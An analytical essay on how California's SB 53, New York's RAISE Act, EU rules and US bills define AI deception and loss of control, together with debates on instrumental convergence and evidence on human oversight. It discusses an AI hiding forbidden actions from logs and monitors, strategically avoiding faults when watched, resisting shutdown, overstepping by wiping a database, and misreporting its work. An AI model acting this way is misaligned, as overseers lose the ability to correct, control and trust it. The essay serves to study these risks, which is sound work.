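SB 53 also excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers and outside researchers set up situations that tempt models to deceive. Without the exception, a developer would risk having to report its own tests whenever they elicited deception, and might run fewer of them. The exception is fairly narrow, so deception during an ordinary coding benchmark, which isn't designed to elicit it, could still count. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, so the results of deception tests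 may become public.

A developer can report only the deception it discovers, so the reporting duty covers a model that somebody eventually catches but not one that deceives its developer completely. The law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they assess the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state, by default every three months. But according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, so each company decides how thoroughly to look for deception.

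SB 53's opening findings describe the danger in more mechanical terms. They refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Hacking and biological attacks are malicious uses, so loss of control is presumably the malfunction. A model that deceives its developer can be both a malfunctioning product, because it does not work as its makers intended, and an adversary, because it works against them.

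### How New York changed its trigger

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. The version legislators passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". They also had to report the theft or "escape" of model weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use. Each incident was reportable only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of *critical harm*, defined as death or serious injury for at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

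The part of that definition on a model's own conduct had already narrowed during drafting. An earlier draft from the New York State Legislature covered harm from a model that acted with "limited human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The version that passed required "no meaningful human intervention", which excluded cases where a person supervised the model loosely but still had a real part in what it did.

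The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe such chapter amendments as a way for the governor to sign bills rather than veto them. The final text of March 2026, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's SB 53. The new article repeats SB 53's deception category word for word, including the exception for tests, but keeps New York's shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

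The old trigger compared the model's behaviour with the user's request. An agent could depart from a request because it misread an instruction, got stuck in a loop or took unwelcome initiative, so the trigger fitted both the supervised-tool picture and the adversarial-agent picture. The new trigger requires deception aimed at the developer's controls. It covers fewer kinds of behaviour but depends much more on the adversarial-agent picture.

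Each trigger also covers cases that the other does not. Suppose an agent openly ignores an instruction to leave a power company's control software alone, and an engineer stops it just before it causes a blackout. The 2025 text would probably have required the developer to report this near miss as evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the 2026 text does not, because the agent deceived nobody and nobody was hurt. Now suppose a model uses a forbidden shortcut to finish a programming task for a user and hides this from its developer's monitoring. This could count as deception under the 2026 text, provided it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the 2025 text, the developer could have argued that the model was acting at the user's request.

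The definition of AI also changed. The 2025 version described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", which is close to the tool picture. The 2026 version refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", as the EU AI Act does. Yet the 2025 version also allowed for the possibility of a less obedient system, because it required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could evade control.

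New York's legislators copied most of the new language from California, so a wish for uniform rules would explain the changes between the two versions as well as a change of mind about AI would. They also left out California's reference to malfunctions and loss of control when they adapted its findings. The amendment still weakened the restrictions on deployment. The 2025 text prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas the 2026 text relies mainly on disclosure and reporting. This makes it more important that developers can detect deception.

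### Two bills in Congress

On the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with a much broader definition of loss of control. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part. It gives seven alternative descriptions of a loss-of-control scenario, including ones in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

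Read literally, the definition includes trivial failures, such as a chatbot acting contrary to its instructions by answering in French when the user asked for English. But the bill also has a separate category of "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Here the bill explicitly treats the system as an adversarial agent, since a system can hide its true objectives only if they differ from the ones it appears to have.

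The bill nevertheless defines AI as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives". Read strictly, this definition would exclude a system that pursued other goals, so the bill would not cover it. A more sensible reading is that people set a system's objectives but training sometimes produces different ones, though the drafters did not spell this out.

The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

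A newer House bill stays closer to California's approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) repeats the deception category almost exactly. It drops the condition that loss of control must cause death or injury, so any loss of control of a frontier model would be a critical safety incident. Like SB 53, the bill does not define loss of control, but the omission matters more here because the bill has no injury requirement to exclude minor failures.

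### Losing control without an adversary

How much these texts cover depends heavily on whether unreliability counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, say it arguably does under the Code's definition, because the definition includes the word "reliably". If an AI system cheats to get a high score on a test, its user arguably cannot reliably direct it to do the task. They also cite a coding system that wiped a production database even though its instructions forbade any changes.

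By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment, reserves the term "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues observe that the deleted database would not meet this definition, because people regained control easily.

The incident alone does not show whether the system misread its instructions or pursued its task in a way it had been told not to, but the owner of the data lost control either way. Stix and colleagues allow for both explanations by distinguishing misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and they argue that malfunctions could cause loss of control even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

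The legal texts would treat such a failure very differently from deception. The table compares the deleted database, assuming nobody was injured, with a hypothetical case in which a model alters its logs to hide from its developer that it bypassed a restriction. The hypothetical model harms nobody but materially increases catastrophic risk.

| Text | Deleted database | Altered logs |
|---|---|---|
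| The Code | Arguably loss of control, since nobody could reliably direct the system | Deception, a listed source of loss of control |
| SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE Act | Not a reportable incident | Reportable |
| The 2025 RAISE Act | Reportable only if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Probably reportable, as unrequested behaviour or a critical failure of controls |
| AI Risk Evaluation bill | A loss-of-control scenario | A loss-of-control scenario and scheming |
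| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | Reportable |

The list of propensities in Appendix 1.3.2 is another reason not to read everything in the Code as a rule about adversaries. It includes resistance to goal modification, "power-seeking" and "colluding" with other AI systems, but also discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. A hiring model that marks down older applicants has one of these propensities without acting as an adversary. The drafters put quotation marks around both "power-seeking" and "hallucinate", probably to show that the words are figurative, so the marks don't separate adversarial propensities from the others.

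A defender of the adversarial reading could reply that this list serves every systemic risk, including threats to fundamental rights, so bias and hallucination belong there for other reasons. The sources listed specifically under loss of control leave out bias, hallucination and unreliable performance. This reply is persuasive about the drafters' main concern. But that narrower list begins with "may emerge from", so it does not limit the definition, and misalignment with human intent can itself arise without hostility. A model trained to please its users, for example, might give them flattering answers when they wanted accurate ones. The Code therefore requires developers to prepare for an adversarial system, but its definition of loss of control also covers systems that are not adversarial.

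### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues sort cases by how bad the outcome is rather than by what caused it. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, though still possible.
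- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

The dividing line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage, a 2011 threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security adjusted for inflation. California uses a similar threshold of $1 billion for catastrophic property damage.

The 12 published scenarios range from about $30 billion in damage to human extinction, so all of them are too severe to be Deviations. The two real incidents, the deleted database and the cheating on tests, are Deviations. They do not show how likely the much larger events in the scenarios are, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate those probabilities.

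They describe severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt) as separate dimensions but use the same economic estimate for both, a weakness they partly acknowledge. Their chart therefore cannot distinguish a very damaging event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. A company that restores its systems an hour after an expensive failure has lost control in a different way from one that spends a year looking for copies of a model. They present the three degrees as rough categories, and the degrees are still useful for that purpose.

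The degrees help separate the size of an event from the question of whether the AI is pictured as a tool or an adversary. A hiring agent that sends 390 rejection letters against its instructions causes a Deviation, whether it misunderstood the recruiter or deliberately got round a restriction. A malfunction in a system that runs a power grid could cause a Bounded loss of control without any deception. Conversely, the model that altered its logs has caused no damage, so the event is at most a Deviation when judged by its outcome. SB 53 still makes it reportable, because a model that can get round its developer's monitoring might later cause something much worse.

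Stix and colleagues base their recommendations on factors outside the model because researchers do not yet understand well how capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control. They advise organisations to examine where they deploy a system, what tools and resources it can reach, and what they authorise it to do with them. Under this approach, an organisation would let a hiring agent rank applicants and draft rejection letters but not send them.

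Such a limit can fail if someone lifts it. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions. The agent might easily persuade a recruiter who has 400 letters to approve that it should send them itself.

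## What each picture assumes about goals

A hiring agent might ask a recruiter for permission to send rejection letters itself because the employer told it to save the recruiter's time. The request would look the same to the recruiter if the agent's training had instead rewarded finished tasks and left it with a tendency to get rid of whatever slows a task down, including approvals.

The tool picture and the adversarial-agent picture rest on different assumptions about where an AI system's objective comes from, whether that objective stays the same across situations, and whether the system's faults depend on anyone watching.

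| | Tool picture | Adversarial-agent picture |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the objective | The user's purpose | Possibly dispositions formed in training |
| Steadiness | The same objective guides the system in testing and in use | The objective that shows in testing may not be the one that guides the system elsewhere |
| Faults | Equally likely whether or not anyone checks | Possibly more likely when the system takes itself to be unchecked |

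One of these assumptions can be false while another holds. A system can have an objective that nobody chose and still make the same mistakes whether or not its supervisor is watching. Checking its outputs would then still show how often it makes them.

### Where the objective comes from

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which leaves open whether people choose the objective. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that explicit objectives are goals the developer encodes directly, for example as a reward for the system to maximise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that people can deduce from the system's behaviour. They may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

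The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose, the use the provider has in mind. The purpose of a program that ranks CVs for a supermarket might be to find good store managers, while its explicit objective is to predict which applicants past recruiters would have hired. If those recruiters favoured applicants from one rival chain, the program may acquire the implicit objective of favouring such applicants too, although nobody at the software firm or the supermarket wanted that.

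The definition is compatible with picturing AI as either a supervised tool or a potential adversary. It allows for objectives that come from training and that nobody chose, but such objectives need not conflict with what the user wants. The guidelines' example is a harmless office assistant that answers questions about documents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

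Researchers have described two main ways training can produce an unwanted objective. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) discusses both in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which criticises arguments that AI will seize power. In *reward mis-specification*, developers reward something that only approximates what they want. For example, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that works in training but produces unwanted behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

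Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue but doubts that they will grow into catastrophic ones, partly because many of the examples involve very simple systems. Language models understand much more about what people mean than those systems do. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence of what the model understands but weaker evidence of what it would do, because somebody is obviously checking the answer to a direct question.

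### Whether the objective holds steady

An employer can rely on the provider's instructions only if the system behaves at work much as it did in the provider's tests. The Act's definition allows for systems that keep learning after deployment and so give different results for the same inputs. But a system's behaviour can also change without further learning when it is in a new situation, as the key-collecting agent's did.

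Gardhouse and colleagues describe a mild case. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The agent lost money in the first trial and did much better in the second, which used improved models and better oversight tools. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its task had not changed, but its new customers could easily talk it into bad deals, which explains the failures without assuming that the agent had a goal opposed to its operators'.

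People can lose control through failures like these even if no AI system gains control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control requires the goals of a system's parts to be sufficiently aligned, but also the ability to change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with disturbances. A supermarket that could not fill its vacancies because its hiring agent kept breaking down would have lost some control in this sense.

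A deceptive system would need a fairly steady aim. To behave well in a test so that it could act differently months later, it would have to keep the same aim throughout while its behaviour changed. A system whose aims changed at random from day to day would be unreliable, but it could not carry out a long deception. Erratic behaviour therefore counts against the tool picture without supporting the adversarial-agent picture.

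### Faults that depend on whether anyone is watching

Suppose the ranking program produces 10,000 scores in a year and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, are faulty. The employer picks 500 at random for review. On average, 5 of these are faulty, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of faults will find about 4. If the employer knows the reviewers' success rate, it can divide 4 by 0.8 to get 5 faults in 500 and correctly conclude that 1 per cent of all the scores are faulty.

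That calculation works for *independent faults*, which are equally likely whether or not anyone checks. A *strategic fault* is one that becomes more likely when the system takes itself to be unchecked. Suppose the system withholds 90 per cent of the faults that would have fallen in checked outputs and behaves as before in the rest. These are the average results:

| | Independent faults | Strategic faults |
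|---|---|---|
| Faults among the 500 checked outputs | 5 | 0.5 |
| Faults the reviewers find | 4 | 0.4 |
| Employer's corrected estimate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Faults among the 9,500 unchecked outputs | 95 | 95 |
| True fault rate | 1% | 0.96% |

The employer now underestimates the fault rate by a factor of almost ten, even though the reviewers are as good as before. Checking outputs measures independent faults but can miss strategic ones.

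A larger sample would help mainly by reducing the number of faults. If the employer checked 5,000 outputs, its estimate would still be 0.1 per cent, but the true rate would fall to 0.55 per cent, because the system would be holding back faults in the half that the employer checked. The estimate would match the true rate only if the employer checked every output.

All this depends on the system predicting better than chance which outputs someone will check. If the employer draws its sample after the scores are final and gives no earlier clue about what it will choose, the faults cannot depend on the choice and the estimate is right again. Everyday checking is more predictable. Recruiters read the CVs of people they are about to interview and seldom read those at the bottom of the list. If the developer retrained the program on the recruiters' corrections, the program could, without any plan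 or hostility, become accurate near the top of the list and stay inaccurate lower down, where nobody had corrected it.

Keeping the sample secret also does not help with faults that reviewers cannot recognise. The employer might have got its 80 per cent figure by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers found. If the real faults are better disguised, for example by convincing but false reasons for a score, the reviewers might catch only 8 per cent of them. They would then find 0.4 faults on average, and the employer would again estimate a fault rate of 0.1 per cent, although the true rate would be 1 per cent.

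A sample in which the reviewers find nothing wrong is also hard to interpret. If 1 per cent of outputs had independent faults, this would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. It would happen about 67 per cent of the time with either the strategic system in the example or an excellent program that had independent faults in 0.1 per cent of its outputs. The result therefore doesn't help the employer tell these two apart. To do that, the employer would have to compare outputs that the system expects to be checked with outputs that it expects to go unchecked.

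According to Chin and colleagues, the capabilities that Meta's safety framework says could lead to loss of control include a model's awareness of being monitored and selective changes in its behaviour in response. Meta has not signed the Code, so this concern is not limited to signatories.

### Whether the law depends on real goals

The calculation does not depend on what goes on inside the system. A car maker could program an engine to run cleanly only when its sensors detect an emissions test. The engine would have no aims of its own, but the test would mislead an inspector just as badly.

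The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a machine's goals without first deciding whether it really has any. Someone who adopts the *intentional stance* towards a thing treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires given those beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with predicting behaviour from a thing's physical make-up or from its design. Good chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict in either way, but an opponent could still expect them to look for a winning move. According to Lancaster University's course page *The Intentional Stance*, the important thing is whether treating the system as if it had intentions lets people predict what it will do.

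We can predict what a simple ranking program will do from its design alone. If it gives weight to years in retail, an applicant with many of them will score well. Attributing goals to a system, known as the intentional stance, becomes more useful for an agent that meets an obstacle and tries another route. But the stance can be too easy to apply. We could say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees without learning anything new about thermostats. A reasonable test for a safety team would be whether it can better predict where a model's faults turn up by treating the model as if it wanted to avoid detection than by treating it as an unreliable machine. If so, the team should plan on that basis, even if it remains unclear whether the model has a mind.

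Lawyers face a related problem, because liability often depends on what somebody intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. If liability required intent, companies could escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin propose two solutions that courts already use in other areas. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and they would judge the people who design, maintain and use it by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

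The program would not be responsible for anything. Ayres and Balkin compare it to an agent acting for a principal, as an employee does for an employer, and argue that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. They also explain that, to protect people's liberty, courts sometimes ask what a person actually had in mind. For instance, a speaker who feared punishment for an honest mistake might not speak at all. Today's programs have no such liberty to protect, so this reason does not apply to them.

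Under these rules, a court could hold a company liable for a hiring agent's false statements about an applicant without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. The rules are less useful for choosing precautions. Independent and strategic faults can both have foreseeable consequences, so a presumption that covers both does not help an employer decide whether checking a sample of the agent's outputs is enough.

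A functional definition of intention would preserve that distinction. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome if its behaviour is organised around bringing it about, so that it tries another route when the first is blocked, changes course when its information changes, and stops once it has succeeded. The system does not have to be conscious. Suppose a model's logs leave out a forbidden action, and the developer fixes the gap. If a software fault caused the omission, the fix should end it. If the model then hides the action in some other way, and does so again after a second fix, the concealment would count as intentional.

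In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly propose that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They draw on experiments in which agents kept to goals and developed strategies. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate legal personhood from the question of how the law assigns intent and responsibility. A court could therefore treat a model's concealment as intentional without giving the model any rights.

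Functional tests can be hard to apply to a single incident, because they need observations under varied conditions and the incident's record may show only one. But neither these tests nor the laws on loss of control require proof that a system has an inner life. The Code, for example, defines deception by the false beliefs that a model systematically produces, and an evaluator could in principle collect evidence of those.

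### Whether most goals favour avoiding shutdown

The best-known explanation of why a system might act against its supervisors, even if nobody designed it to, is *instrumental convergence*. According to this thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, some means are useful for almost any end. Staying in operation is one, because it would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of possible goals. An agent is therefore likely to try to avoid being switched off. A hiring agent told to fill ten posts would have a reason to avoid the stop button, because stopping would leave the posts unfilled.

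The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because the effort and the risk of failure are too great. Gallow then uses decision theory to work out what a perfectly rational agent with random desires would choose, and finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more options later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, an agent whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

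*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the argument about shutdown does not need a bias across random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that stops too early achieves less of it, and this follows from the goal itself. For example, an agent sent to buy milk will not bring it back if someone switches the agent off on the way to the shop. The reply is persuasive for agents that already have such goals, and companies mostly build agents for tasks that take time. It establishes that an agent shut down early achieves less of its goal, but the agent might still accept shutdown if it also cares about something else, such as doing what its user asks.

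In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original thesis by defining power as the range of results an agent can bring about. By doing nothing, an agent that survives can usually bring about the same result as if it had been destroyed, and it can bring about other results too. Survival therefore gives it more power, and an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that doing nothing is equivalent to being destroyed, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation.

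Real choices also involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one agents with unknown goals would tend to choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants to prevent the few terrible ones, while one that finds most outcomes poor wants a better chance of the few excellent ones. The thesis predicts more about agents with a realistic chance of nearly absolute power than about agents surrounded by powerful rivals, and a recruitment agent in a supermarket chain is much more like the second kind.

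Other critics reject the idea of an agent with a single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that humans and other evolved agents do not work this way, although many scenarios about dangerous AI assume that one overriding goal determines everything else. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent might value people's preferences as well as its task. Survival might then serve one of its goals without serving all of them taken together.

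Thorstad applies this point to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong. If a recruiter halts a batch of rejection letters, the agent has reason to suspect that the letters are mistaken. That evidence would influence only an agent that cared about mistakes or about the recruiter's wishes.

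Another theorem, by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, addresses whether training produces such an agent. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of values that leads to the best performance in training. If one of these sets favours shutting down in some new situation, we can swap the value of being shut down with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to. The new set fits the training just as well but favours carrying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. At most half of the possible sets can therefore favour shutdown, and the share shrinks as the number of such states grows.

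Thorstad considers it implausible that all possible sets of values are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one and could do many other things with it. Language models also apply what they have learned to new cases. This is a strong objection to the equal-likelihood assumption, but it does not show that models will generalise correctly about shutdown, which depends on what their training taught them.

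Researchers also disagree about whether an agent would resist changes to its goals, a possibility the Code lists under loss of control. Gallow finds some bias towards preserving desires, while Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad's main target in both papers is the claim that AI systems would resist people so far as to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The laws set much lower thresholds, and the stop button in Article 14 has to work even when a system is processing a batch of CVs. Thorstad does not expect critics to dispute that, without substantial intervention, some leading systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of whether training by reward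 encourages such behaviour, concludes that the philosophical criticisms change what researchers have to demonstrate but do not remove the safety concern. The argument from instrumental goals is therefore a good reason to test particular systems for resistance, but not to predict that all capable systems will resist.

### A worst-case assumption as a rule about proof

A developer can plan for a deceptive model without believing that it has one. Medicines regulators require manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe, even when they have no reason to think it is unsafe. The requirement determines who has to produce evidence and what happens if there isn't enough. Ayres and Balkin's presumption about intention is similar, since a court could apply it while believing that the program intended nothing.

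The burden of proof matters for AI systems because both an excellent system and a strategic one can produce a clean sample of outputs. If critics must show that a system has strategic faults, a clean sample will usually end the discussion. A developer that must rule out such faults will need other evidence, or will have to show that the system could not do serious harm even if it had them.

Current laws only partly adopt the worst-case assumption. The Code requires evaluators to guard against deception but leaves the provider to judge the remaining risk. Neither SB 53 nor Article 26 requires a company to prove a system safe before releasing or using it.

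The main argument against a worst-case rule is that it makes systems perform worse. Thorstad gives the example of a training method by Cullen and colleagues that produces agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs, and therefore no reason to delay shutdown. In a simple grid game, an agent can press a button that extends play from two moves to five. Agents trained in the usual way often learn to press it and collect both coins. The specially trained agents press it only about half the time, and would do so even if the longer game offered far more coins. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and argues that we should know how serious shutdown resistance is before accepting them.

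Thorstad also argues that the unusual level of political concern about AI catastrophe needs an equally strong argument to support it. That is a fair standard for a law that would prohibit useful systems. But a duty to test a model, or to keep it away from its own logs, is much less burdensome and so needs less support.

A rule could also require too much. Nobody can prove that a system has no hidden aims, so a law that required such proof would amount to a ban. Developers can more easily show what a system with hidden aims could do, because that depends largely on its abilities and the tools it can reach. For example, a hiring agent that can only draft rejection letters cannot send one by itself, whatever its aims.

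## Experiments on whether people catch AI faults

Even if a hiring agent can only draft rejection letters, someone still has to notice when a letter is about to go to the wrong applicant. Treating AI as a supervised tool means assuming that a competent person will notice, and researchers have tested this assumption by planting errors in AI output.

### From government algorithms to human-AI teams

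Researchers doubted human supervisors before today's language models existed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared what such policies expect of people with the evidence on how people use algorithms. The vast majority of that research suggested that people could not oversee algorithms reliably. Green argued that policies assuming otherwise create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm.

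Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes in a summary of earlier research. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a good applicant because the system mistakenly scored them low. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem the system did not flag, such as a forged diploma.

Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking people for a judgement, showing them the AI's advice, and counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, this method separates automation bias from other errors of reasoning. But the method may understate automation bias in ordinary work, because people who decide before seeing the advice are less likely to over-rely on it.

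Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and compared people working with an AI system to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

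These figures measure overall performance rather than the share of errors people caught, but they are still relevant to the tool picture. A person who accepted every answer would do as well as the AI. If the pair did worse than the AI, the person's changes must have made the results worse overall. So oversight can fail when people overrule correct outputs as well as when they accept wrong ones.

The losses might have been limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update to the 2024 analysis by the same three researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better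 of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison.

The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each step. Still, newer systems show the same pattern as older ones. AI usually helps people do better, but adding a person to a system that is already better than they are does not usually improve the result.

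### Overseeing a coding agent

The most direct recent evidence on catching faults comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two a *silent defect*, an error that passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

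Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. How many they found depended on their skill and on what had just happened:

| Situation or group | Silent defects found and fixed |
|---|---|
| First round | 28% |
| Second round, after participants had seen their first results | 51% |
| Straight after a task with a visible failure | 50% |
| After a visible failure followed by a correct task | 9% |
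| Beginners in Python (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. The 9 per cent figure is one defect out of 11, though, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The improvement in the second round is more encouraging, but since every participant received feedback, it may reflect practice as well as feedback.

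Participants were usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the task in which they caught the defect.

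Visible activity was a poor sign of careful checking. People who fixed a defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed one. Those who fixed a defect may have been using the extra time to read and think. An employer that judged its recruiters' diligence by their clicks could easily reward those who check less carefully.

### Training, interfaces and staffing

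A defender of human oversight could reply that these volunteers were not the trained, well-supported people Article 26 requires. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this reply. It compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Experts on realistic tasks showed some bias in three studies, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

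Thirteen studies are too few to settle whether knowledge of the subject helps, but the programming experiment also suggests that it does. Advanced programmers did best, though they still missed six of their 14 silent defects. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A supermarket should therefore choose supervisors who know how to hire store managers over those who use AI the most.

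The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. A hiring program would discourage corrections in the same way if it let reviewers accept a rejection with one click but required a written justification to override it.

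AI explanations have mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when it provided an explanation. Both findings could be true. If the AI is usually right, a persuasive explanation raises people's average score even if it also leads them to accept some of the AI's errors.

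Better displays have so far done more to save time than to reduce errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used an existing display that lists the agent's steps. One participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

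The researchers then tried three other ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, participants using a new interface based on these results found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

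*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the common recommendation that people supervise agents while they work, arguing that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors. But participants in the browser studies often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. Seeing more of the process gives a supervisor more chances to find an error, but also more reasons to believe there isn't one.

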